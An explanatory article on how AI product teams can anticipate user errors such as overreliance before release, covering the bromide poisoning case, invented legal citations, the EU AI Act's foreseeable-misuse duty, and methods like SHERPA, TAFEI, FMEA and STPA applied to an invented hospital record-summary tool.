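# Anticipating user errors before an AI system is released: methods, evidence and limits

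## What counts as a user error, and who is expected to foresee it

Anticipating user errors means working out, before a product's release, how ordinary people may misuse it or misjudge its output, and changing the product to make these errors less frequent or less harmful. The practice developed in aviation and spread to medical devices, industrial plants and software. Developers of AI systems now use it too, but their problem is somewhat different because chatbot users have to decide whether to believe what they read, whereas pilots mostly operate controls.

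*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), he had decided to cut chloride from his diet as an experiment on himself. He consulted ChatGPT, then bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and is toxic in large amounts. Within a day of admission the man was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital before the symptoms cleared.

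The physicians never saw the man's conversation, so the exact wording of the chatbot's answer is unknown. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They thought the swap the man had read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the answer was passable for those purposes, but the man, who had studied nutrition at college, judged that it applied to his food, where it was dangerous.

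Newer chatbots no longer seem to have this fault. In October 2026 the newsletter writer Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the same question to four of them. None repeated the suggestion, though Illingworth worried about how much the answers left out. The test was small and informal, and it examined only the models' answers. People will continue to take answers from one setting and apply them in another.

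### Use error, overreliance and underreliance

A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result neither the user nor the designer intended. The term does not imply blame. The man with the bromide made a use error, and so does an accountant who accidentally uploads last year's spreadsheet and receives an accurate summary of the wrong figures.

Overreliance is a use error in which a person accepts wrong or incomplete AI output. Courts have produced an unusually good record of it, since lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing documents that cite cases invented by a language model. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 court decisions about such content worldwide, about 90% of them written in 2025. The figure comes from a database maintained by the Paris-based researcher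 Damien Charlotin. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. In a typical entry, from a Florida federal case of January 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer had submitted an amended complaint containing fabricated case law.

These figures cover only the errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without errors or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Some of the rise probably reflects wider use of AI and closer attention from judges.

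Underreliance is the opposite error, in which a person rejects or ignores a correct AI output. For example, a nurse whose monitoring software has raised nine false alarms in one shift might silence the tenth, which is real. These errors are harder to find in records because a correct warning that someone dismissed often leaves no trace, whereas an invented citation may lead to a written ruling. A team that builds its error list from published incidents will therefore tend to include mostly cases of overreliance.

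### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Much of the vocabulary for human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who sorted errors by the point at which a plan went wrong. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises slips and lapses in Reason's scheme as failures to carry out an adequate plan. A slip is a failure of attention that shows in what the person does, while a lapse is a failure of memory that others can't see. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan itself was wrong.

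One of the junior doctors interviewed for *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* made a slip, confusing nitroglycerin with nitroprusside, which was close to it in the alphabetical list on the screen. Another had a lapse and forgot to suspend a patient's thrombosis prophylaxis before an operation, so the surgery had to be postponed to another day.

Reason further divided mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. In a rule-based mistake, a person applies a familiar rule to a situation it does not fit. A lawyer who files an invented citation may be following a rule that was reliable for decades, that a text with two party names, a court, a volume and a page number refers to a real case. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person lacks the knowledge the decision requires or has it wrong. For example, the man who ate bromide did not know that it is toxic.

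*Prescribing errors by junior doctors* found that some errors fitted more than one of these categories, and that an error usually had several contributing conditions, which could lie in the prescriber, the team, the task, the patient or the working environment. Writers also disagree about how broadly to define "error". The term "use error" covers both failures of execution and wrong plans. According to *What do family physicians consider an error*, Reason at first used "error" only for failures of execution, and the US Institute of Medicine later extended it to wrong plans.

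With AI systems, a larger share of user errors are mistakes rather than slips. A chatbot offers little more than a text box, and language models cope well with misspelt or clumsy wording, so typing slips seldom do lasting damage. Errors matter more when the user judges whether the output is true, complete and applicable to the case at hand. A false answer often reads as fluently as a true one, so the user can do everything as planned and still come to harm.

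This argument is based on the nature of the task, not on a count of errors, and it has exceptions. Pasting a confidential file into the wrong window is a slip. So is approving a folder deletion out of habit when an AI agent (a system that acts on the user's behalf) requests it.

Slips and mistakes need different remedies from a designer. A confirmation box can catch a slip because the user sees at once that they didn't intend the action, but a user who is making a mistake does intend it and will confirm.

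### The two switches

People have looked for the causes of user errors in design since the Second World War. Investigators had blamed pilot error for a series of runway crashes of the American B-17 bomber. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis then examined the cockpit and found that the switches for the flaps and landing gear had similar shapes and sat side by side. A pilot who had just landed and meant to retract the flaps could retract the wheels instead.

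In Reason's later terms, this error was a slip, because the pilot made the right movement on the wrong control. Chapanis's remedy, which designers call shape coding, was to put a small wheel on the end of the landing-gear control and a wedge on the end of the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

The pilots were trained and had every reason to be careful. When many such people make the same error, the most likely cause is something they share, which here was the control panel. Cases like this led to the view that user error is often designer error, and to the expectation that the designer should have foreseen it. The remedy is harder to apply to AI. Chapanis could give the switches different knobs because he knew which was which, but the developer of a language model does not know in advance which of its answers will be false, and so cannot simply mark them for the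 user.

### Three meanings of "misuse"

Writers on AI use "misuse" in three senses. In automation research, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used it in 1997 to mean excessive trust, where people rely on an automated system when they should not. They called neglecting a system that would have helped "disuse". In product law, misuse is any use outside the maker's intended purpose, regardless of how much the user trusts the product. In security work, and often in everyday speech, the word implies malicious use, such as fraud or an attack on somebody's computer.

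The same episode can be misuse under one definition and proper use under another. A lawyer who uses a legal research tool as its vendor advertises, and believes in a case that does not exist, has misused the tool in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, which is relying on automation too much. This is not misuse in product law, because the lawyer used the tool for its intended purpose. A pupil who asks a homework assistant about a rash, and then has a doctor check the answer, has misused it only in the product-law sense.

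Calling excessive trust "overreliance" and keeping "misuse" for its legal sense removes the confusion. Malice is a separate subject with its own methods because attackers, unlike people acting in good faith, study a product's defences and adapt to them.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes foreseeing misuse a legal duty for some developers. Article 3(13), as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but could come about through "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or through contact with other systems, whether or not they use AI. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has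 one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes the standard as "readily predictable human behaviour".

The bromide case comes close to meeting this definition. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson answered questions about it by pointing to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. Whether a diet experiment counts as treatment is debatable, but it was easy to predict that people would ask a chatbot about their health.

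A provider's terms of service do not always determine what a product is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its examples or positioning of the product promote them. Those uses are then part of the intended purpose, even if the provider had called them misuse.

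Article 9 requires only providers of high-risk systems to assess foreseeable misuse. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification and uses in the administration of justice. A general chatbot that answers a question about salt would probably be neither, so the legal duty is much narrower than careful practice. A company that changes the purpose of somebody else's system, and so makes it high-risk, may take on the provider's obligations.

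In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks that may arise in intended use and foreseeable misuse, along with any found through monitoring after release. It must adopt measures to address these risks, giving design changes priority over warnings and training. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

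The drafting leaves unclear whether a provider must reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse or only evaluate them. The step on adopting measures refers back only to the risks of intended use, so on a strict reading, evaluating the risks of misuse would be enough. But a later paragraph of the same article calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps, and Recital 65 also mentions mitigation for foreseeable misuse. The wider reading seems better, though only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

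The legal term also covers use in bad faith. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System* reads Article 9 as requiring an assessment of what a malicious actor might do. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats deliberate circumvention of safeguards as something a provider can reasonably foresee, in its passage on banning AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. A provider that lists only honest errors may therefore have done only part of what the law requires.

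Article 9 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and some online copies still show that date, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. Under the final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. A system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A product now in early design may well reach the market after December 2027.

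Teams do this work in much the same order whether or not the law applies. They list the use errors they can predict, rank them, and choose mitigations for the worst. They test the changed product on people before release. After release, they observe what users do and add the errors they failed to predict to the list for the next version.

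## Predicting errors by going through the task step by step

A team can start an error list by writing down each step the user has to take and working out how it might go wrong. Methods that do this are known as human error identification. They require a description of the task but no working product, so a team can use them before anything is built, while the design is still easy to change. Teams also borrow two broader methods from safety engineering, which cover failures by machines and organisations as well as users.

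### Hierarchical task analysis

The description usually comes from hierarchical task analysis. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* explains its three elements: goals (what the person wants to achieve), operations (what the person does to achieve them) and plans (the order of the operations). In their example of buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine, the goal is to get the bar, the operations include inserting a coin and pressing a button, and the plan puts them in order. An analyst can split any operation into smaller ones, and stops when the steps are small enough to imagine how each could fail.

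Suppose that a hospital is developing a tool that uses a language model to summarise patient records. (The example is invented.) A doctor on a night shift must prescribe a drug for a patient who arrived an hour ago and whose record runs to several hundred pages. The goal is a suitable prescription, and the operations might be these:

1. Open the patient's record and request a summary.
2. Read the summary.
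3. Check the summary against the record.
4. Find out whether the patient has any allergies.
5. Enter the prescription.
6. Tell the nurse about the treatment.

The plan is for the doctor to do the steps in order. If step 3 reveals a discrepancy, the doctor goes by the record, and if step 4 leaves any doubt, the doctor asks the patient before prescribing.

Even this short list includes a guess about users, because a busy doctor may not consider step 3 part of the job. Baber and Stanton, in *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, advise analysts to record the source of each task description, since one taken from the handbook may differ from one taken from experienced users.

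### SHERPA

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) adds a fixed set of error modes to a hierarchical task analysis. The analyst and somebody who knows the work first assign every step at the lowest level to one of five classes: action, retrieval of information, checking, selection or communication. Each class has its own error modes. The version in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of inserting a breathing tube through the neck, has 24 modes in total. Ten are for actions, such as "too little/much" and "wrong object, right action". Six are for checks, including leaving out a check, doing it incompletely and doing it at the wrong time.

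The expert then judges which error modes are credible for the step. For each credible mode, the analyst describes the error, its consequence and any later step at which the user could recover from it. The analyst also rates the error's probability and criticality and proposes a remedy. The resulting table can go straight into the error list. The work requires little technical expertise. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, seven participants had one training session and then did the analysis in three focus groups of 57 to 85 minutes, rating probability and criticality as low, medium or high.

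A table for the patient-summary tool, with one error for each step, could look like the one below. The ratings are illustrative, and a real team would get them from ward staff.

| Step and class | Error mode | What the doctor does | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Criticality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection | Wrong selection | Opens the record of another patient with the same surname | Accurate summary of the wrong person | Step 2, if the age or illness does not fit | Low | High | Show name and date of birth above the summary |
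| 2. Retrieval | Retrieval incomplete | Stops reading before the last paragraph, which mentions kidney disease | Dose too high for the patient's kidneys | Step 3 | Medium | High | Put facts that affect prescribing first |
| 3. Checking | Check omitted | Does not check the summary against the record | A false or missing statement affects treatment | Only if a pharmacist or nurse notices | High | High | Link each statement to its source in the record |
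| 4. Retrieval | Wrong information obtained | Takes silence about allergies to mean there are none | Patient receives a drug they are allergic to | Step 5, if the prescribing software has its own allergy alert | Medium | High | Always show an allergy line, with different wording for "none" and "not recorded" |
| 5. Action | Too much | Types 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Overdose | Pharmacist's review | Low | High | Warn about doses outside the usual range |
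| 6. Communication | Communication incomplete | Names the drug but not the fact that nobody has confirmed the allergies | Nurse assumes that somebody has | Nurse asks the patient | Medium | High | Copy unconfirmed items into the handover note |

SHERPA handles the typing error in step 5 well, since anyone watching the screen could see it. The allergy error in step 4 is harder because it lies in the doctor's belief that the tool would have listed any allergy. A doctor who reads a summary that lists no allergies and then prescribes penicillin does the same things whether or not the patient is allergic. None of SHERPA's modes describes a wrong conclusion from missing information, so "wrong information obtained" is a rough fit, and another analyst might have chosen "information not obtained". The error is in the table only because the task analysis gave allergies their own step. If the analyst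 had gone directly from reading the summary to entering the prescription, there would have been no obvious place for it.

A doctor can omit the check in step 3 by forgetting it or by assuming that the tool has already done it. A reminder would help with the first cause but would probably annoy a doctor who saw no need to check. Confusion about who has checked does occur with AI products. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes a hospital service that had used software to outline organs on scans for a year. In some early cases, it was unclear whether anyone had checked the outlines before the treatment plan was approved. A team could partly address this problem in SHERPA by adding a column for the belief that would make the error seem reasonable to the user.

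### TAFEI

Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), which Baber and Stanton have developed since 1991, describes the machine as well as the user. The analyst chooses one goal and writes a task analysis for it, then draws a diagram of the states the machine passes through on the way to the goal, noting what it is "waiting for" in each. The analyst then labels the moves between states with the user's actions and enters every pair of states in a grid called the transition matrix. A transition is impossible if the machine does not allow it. Allowed transitions are legal if they lead towards the goal and illegal if they do not.

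Baber and Stanton illustrate this with a wristwatch. Pulling its knob out one stop lets the user change the date, and pulling it out two stops lets them change the time. For someone who wants to change the time, the first transition is illegal, although nothing is wrong with the watch. Baber and Stanton's chapter of the same title uses a cash machine as an example, where choosing "balance" is illegal for a person who came for cash. The method produces a list of illegal transitions, which the designer then tries to make impossible. In London, a TAFEI analysis and field studies of Underground ticket machines led to a design that offered fewer options at each state and replaced the buttons with a touch screen.

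The patient-summary tool might have four states: record open, summary displayed, source entry displayed, and prescription form open. It is legal for the doctor to go from the summary to the source entry and then to the form. Going straight from the summary to the form is possible but illegal, because it skips the check. The designer could block this route by keeping the form closed until the doctor has opened the source entries. TAFEI is good at finding such routes, and it applies to the many ordinary buttons, approvals and exports in AI products.

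The state diagram does not represent the model's output well. One state, "Summary displayed", covers every summary the model could produce, including one that omits an allergy and one that contains an invented drug. Whether the doctor should go on to prescribe depends on which summary is on the screen. The analyst could draw separate states for correct and incorrect summaries, but the software could not detect which state it was in, so it could not block the wrong transition. If the doctor can also type follow-up questions, every possible answer is a further state.

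Baber and Stanton insist on a single goal for each diagram because the number of states can grow very quickly. They also prefer products that offer few options at a time, whereas a chat window accepts any request at any moment. They write that the original method handled slips comfortably but not always mistakes, which is a serious limitation with AI products.

### FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the product or the process instead of the user. The US military first described it in 1949, and engineers have since extended it to cover use errors, particularly with medical devices (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2024, *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model*).

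The team divides the product into parts or the process into steps. For each one, it writes down what should happen and how this could fail (the failure mode). It also records the immediate effect, the final effect on the user or the whole system, the cause, and any existing safeguard. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, which helps it decide what to deal with first. The output is a table of failures and recommended changes, which the team is supposed to update whenever the design changes.

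FMEA depends on people from different professions working together. With the patient-summary tool, a developer may know that the model can't read scanned letters, and a nurse may know that the old allergy clinic sent its results as scanned letters. They need both facts to write the row in which an allergy is missing from the summary, the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient has a reaction. SHERPA's table includes the same accident, but the FMEA row also gives the technical cause, which somebody can fix.

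Teams have applied FMEA at least three times to one AI product, the Radiation Planning Assistant. This software, developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines organs and tumours on a scan and plans the radiation dose. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) summarises the series. The first analysis, of a treatment for cervical cancer, found 68 potential failure modes. The second covered outlining and planning more widely and found 290, of which 126 were unique to automation. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of the 290 was in the steps where the outlines are edited, reviewed and uploaded.

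In the third analysis, physicists, software developers and quality assurance engineers each asked a language model of their choice for further failures, then decided as a group which to keep. The models produced 190 suggestions. After removing duplicates and vague or irrelevant ones, the team had 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed. The team gave the highest risk score to "QA step bypassed", in which users skip the quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. The second-highest score went to a failure in which everyone assumes that a colleague is responsible for checking, and the third-highest to one in which nobody has the job of checking the outlines.

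A list of steps easily misses beliefs like these, so FMEA can capture them only if somebody thinks of them. The second analysis had already listed omitted quality checks and attributed them to excessive trust in the software. Nair and colleagues treat their version of this error as new because it comes from confusion about who is responsible. The two causes are similar, but the difference affects the remedy, since a hospital can resolve the confusion by naming the person responsible. Two groups of clinical users in South Africa said that their own procedures made a skipped check unlikely, but agreed that people could become complacent if they had the impression that the software "has already checked everything".

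A task analysis that names who performs each check can still miss a problem if that person is the wrong one for the check. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested the same kind of process at the points where people have to act. Participants detected no errors when uploading and approving outlines. The staff who did this step were not the ones trained to check outlines, but a task analysis would have shown it as a check that someone had performed.

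FMEA requires the team to divide the product into functions, which works poorly for generative AI. Unlike a pump, whose parts do different things, a language model that summarises patient records has no separate component for allergies. The team can list "summarise the record" as a single function, but there is no obvious limit to the number of ways to do this badly. The team can still sort these failures into types: the tool produces no summary, leaves something out, includes too much or states something false. Doing so makes the team less likely to overlook a whole type of failure, though it still has to imagine the individual cases.

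The result also depends on who takes part. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, the first of the three analyses, calls FMEA "by nature subjective" because it includes the team's experience and bias, and recommends continued monitoring of the software in use. Formal standards don't remove the problem. Perreault and colleagues cite a 1991 review of FMEAs from nine suppliers. All the FMEAs had at least some of the same seven defects, such as undefined causes and too narrow a scope, even though the military standard in the suppliers' contracts addressed all seven.

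### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. It rests on an accident model that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, proposed in the early 2000s. The analysis has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them.
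2. It draws the control structure. This shows who or what controls what, through which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, it looks for circumstances in which the action would be dangerous because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or too long or too short.
4. It works out why each of these unsafe control actions might occur. The explanations are called loss scenarios, and the team turns them into safety requirements.

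In the hospital example, the doctor is a controller, prescribing is a control action, and the summary is part of the feedback about the patient. The third and fourth steps might produce this:

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The doctor does not prescribe penicillin to a patient who needs it | The summary lists an allergy that later tests ruled out, and the doctor believes the list is up to date |
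| Wrong | The doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it | The summary contains nothing about allergies, and the doctor believes there are none |
| Mistimed | The doctor prescribes a blood thinner before seeing the latest blood result | The summary dates from the morning, and the doctor believes it updates itself |
| Wrong duration | The doctor lets a course of antibiotics run too long | The summary gives no end date, and the doctor believes a colleague has set one |

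Every scenario in the table involves a false belief. STPA is well suited to finding these because it assumes that each controller acts on a model of the thing it controls, and it treats errors in that model as a standard cause of accidents. It therefore readily covers the doctor who takes silence about allergies to mean there are none. A method that concentrates on harmful actions could easily miss the first row, in which the doctor does nothing.

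In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the search for unsafe control actions needed little change. The causes they identified included users misunderstanding what the system does or how to use it. For example, a doctor who does not understand the reason for an alarm might order the wrong test. Someone auditing only the warning model could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this problem.

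Other parts needed more adaptation. Who controls whom can change. A warning system is an aid when doctors may ignore it, but it effectively becomes a controller when the hospital requires them to follow it. Retraining or an update can also change the AI after release, so that safeguards designed for the old version no longer fit. Rismani and her co-authors added this as a class of loss scenario that ordinary STPA does not usually consider. They also admit that control and feedback can't capture every interaction between people, such as joint decisions and social influence. The same limit probably applies when a user and a chatbot work out a plan together over a long conversation.

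More recent work still focuses on the user. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* uses STPA to look for unsafe actions by both the doctor and the software. The possible causes include misleading explanations and automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine).

A thorough STPA is laborious. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which can lead to 80 unsafe control actions (four per control action) and 320 loss scenarios.

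Language models can do some of this writing. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With its help, they identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The hazard analysis took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. It included some hazards that the three researchers thought they would otherwise have missed, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. People still had to judge which hazards mattered, and the researchers designed safeguards for only three. The only control action they took through the last two steps was developers replacing or adjusting the model. A team interested in use errors would have started with how a hiker reads and acts on a recommendation.

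### Trying the methods on open-ended products

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA) to a product that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models, held workshops with 15 artists, and then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and use by a film-maker. They identified more than 50 potential failures and hazards in total, without detailed knowledge of the model. The lead author needed 10 to 12 hours to apply one method to one stage.

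Examining the data filters one by one with FMEA revealed a failure that the team had not seen discussed before: a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. STPA revealed this failure too, along with failures between teams, such as safety requirements that arrive too late for developers to act on.

For the film-maker, the team used the artists' accounts to describe a process of seven steps, from brainstorming to revising the storyboard, and applied FMEA to three of them: entering the prompt, generating the images and selecting from them. In most of the 11 failures, the artist fails to get a usable picture. One is an error of judgement, in which the artist selects an image that could harm its audience. The team listed safety filters that did not work and problems in training as causes, but not what the artist knew or assumed about the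 audience. Because FMEA was developed around components, looking for the cause in the product is perhaps natural, but a team studying use error has to ask deliberately about the user.

Practitioners have similar reservations. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 people from six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. They liked the ordered steps of both FMEA and STPA. They could easily name failure modes with FMEA but doubted that they would find them all, and they noticed that it has no systematic way to consider how people interact with the system. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and lists four ways an action can be unsafe, but thought companies would find it harder to learn. These were first impressions, formed after the interviewer had explained each method in about five minutes.

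Some also wondered how either method could work for a system with no defined use or with many, such as a large language model. This difficulty affects all four methods, because each requires the analyst to know what the user is trying to do. The hospital may have built its tool to summarise records, but if the tool has a text box, a doctor will eventually ask it whether a dose is safe for a child, or ask it to write a letter to the family. Neither task is in the list of six steps, and each can lead to different errors. The doctor might not notice that the letter reveals a diagnosis the patient wanted to keep private.

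The usual solution is to analyse particular tasks instead of the whole product. In the later study of three AI systems, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a subject for the image generators, because nobody could tell which hazards were within anyone's control. They therefore limited that part of the analysis to producing and distributing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. This makes the work manageable but leaves out every task the team did not choose. The team should therefore base its choice on evidence about what people ask for, where there is any, and include at least one task for which the product was not intended.

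Time also limits how many tasks a team can analyse. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed FMEA in hospital care for children and adolescents over six months. Staff proposed 19 subjects and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because the participants had no time. A software team with a release date is unlikely to do much better, so it makes sense to start with the two or three tasks in which an unnoticed error would do the most harm.

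## Question sets, failure lists and software that help AI teams anticipate errors

SHERPA's error modes cover the ways a person can get any step wrong, whether the product is a kettle or a language model. They don't cover how AI products in particular tend to fail, or how people react when that happens. To fill this gap, companies and universities have made ready-made lists of failures, questions for the team to discuss, and programs that draft entries for the error list or look up similar accidents. None of these requires a full task analysis, so a team can use them early in a project, when it may have only a rough idea of the product.

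### The HAX Playbook

Many teams don't look for failures early in development. Hong, Fourney and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who worked on products that process language. Teams often skipped early prototypes or tried them only on idealised scenarios, because they lacked tools and had little time. According to Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, problems in how people and AI interact often come to light late in development, when they usually cost more to fix.

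Microsoft created the *HAX Playbook* (HAX stands for "human-AI experience") in response to these findings. A team answers a few questions about its planned product, and the Playbook generates scenarios in which the product succeeds or fails. It includes advice on imitating the AI's behaviour cheaply, so that designers can watch test users react before the real system exists. The team can also export the scenarios to its project-tracking software, to make sure that somebody tests or fixes each one before release.

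The failures fall into four categories. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, trace them to Herbert Clark's account of how people in conversation reach a shared understanding. Suppose that a cook asks a smart speaker to set a timer for fifteen minutes. Each category is a different way for this to go wrong:

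- **Attention:** the speaker does not notice that the cook is talking to it.
- **Perception:** it hears "fifty" instead of "fifteen".
- **Understanding:** it hears the words correctly but sets an alarm for a quarter past the hour.
- **Response:** it has no timer function, so it can't do what the cook wants.

All four describe what the machine does wrong. Whether the dinner burns also depends on whether the cook notices the speaker confirming "fifty minutes". To turn a Playbook scenario into an entry for the error list, the team has to add how the user would find out about the failure and what the user would do if they didn't notice it.

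Users and developers also see failures differently. In *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures* (2020), users could not tell what had gone wrong in 68.8% of the failures that a developer would class as a misread intention. Baughan and colleagues collected 199 failures from 107 users of voice assistants and sorted them into 12 sources, adapting the Playbook's categories. People readily forgave an assistant that woke up by mistake, but lost more trust when it kept listening after they had finished speaking. If their request was ambiguous, they tended to blame themselves. After a failure, they often stopped using the assistant for that task for a while, which resembles what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

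In their evaluation, Hong, Fourney and colleagues found that the Playbook could encourage teams to plan for failures as well as ideal cases, give them a standard way to describe failures from the user's side, and help designers, data scientists and engineers discuss them. A team could gain all these planning benefits and still prepare for the wrong failures. Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) add in *fAIlureNotes* that the Playbook does not work with a specific AI model, so designers get little sense of how their own model will behave.

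The Playbook is also dated. Microsoft published the Playbook's page in April 2021 and last changed it in May 2023, and the tool is still a preview for conversational agents and text prediction. Misheard words were a large problem for products at the time. Current chatbots rarely misread a plain request, and their fluent but wrong answers are a bigger problem.

### Microsoft's questions about overreliance

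Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025), in *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, deal with exactly this failure. Their framework, which Microsoft publishes as a guide for product teams, is meant for products whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. It has three risk factors, each with questions for the team and ways of finding the answers. For the invented patient-summary tool in the previous section, the result might look like this:

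| Risk factor | Main questions | Answer for the patient-summary tool | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes | What mistakes can the output contain? How often? How easily can users detect them? | The summary sometimes omits an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter. Doctors can't easily notice something that is missing. | Systematic measurement, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, user feedback |
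| Impact | What happens if a user accepts a mistake? How does this differ between uses? | The patient may receive a dangerous drug. The same omission does little harm if the doctor only wants the date of the last admission. | Impact assessment |
| User characteristics | Which users are more likely to accept a mistake? | Doctors who are new to the ward, know little about AI or trust the tool highly | Existing research, surveys |

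Every answer to the question about frequency involves some risk. Users will encounter more mistakes if they are common, but rare mistakes may be harder to spot. A doctor who has read two hundred accurate summaries has little reason to check the next one. Improving the model therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but those that remain may be no less dangerous.

Microsoft suggests that the team imagine the news headline that would follow if users relied on the product too much. In its example, people new to their jobs use a product whose documents may omit information needed for business decisions, and the headline is "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data." A headline for the hospital might be "Patient Given Penicillin After AI Summary Omits Allergy." The exercise is useful because, to write a headline, the team has to specify who relied on what and what happened,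 which is most of an entry in an error list.

Headlines are mostly about spectacular accidents, though. Newspapers are unlikely to report that every doctor wastes ten minutes a shift rechecking correct summaries. The framework is meant to help users accept correct outputs as well as reject incorrect ones, but its risk questions are all about accepting incorrect ones. A team should also ask who might ignore a correct summary, and why.

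The second half of the framework sets three design goals. Users should have a realistic idea of what the system can do, what mistakes it makes and roughly how it works. They should be able to tell when they need to verify an output, and verifying it should be easy. In the hospital, designers might put a notice above the summary saying that scanned letters are not covered, mark the statements where the model's uncertainty is highest, and link each statement to its source.

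The team can also use each goal to find errors before choosing a remedy. For example, it can ask whether the doctor knows that the tool writes new text instead of copying it from the record, and whether checking a statement takes ten seconds or ten minutes. Microsoft considers the risk higher when the AI can act before the user has a chance to review what it is doing. It also warns that many mitigations can backfire and tells teams to test them with users.

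The framework draws on many studies of overreliance, which is a good reason to take its risk factors seriously. But it would take a separate trial to show that a team working through its questions predicts more errors than a team that simply talks about the product for an hour.

### Google's People + AI Guidebook

*Errors + Graceful Failure* is a chapter of the People + AI Guidebook, which Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group wrote for product teams. It starts from a disagreement between designers and users about what an error is. Designers usually define "user errors" and blame the user for misusing the product, while users talk of "system errors" and blame the designer for making the product too inflexible.

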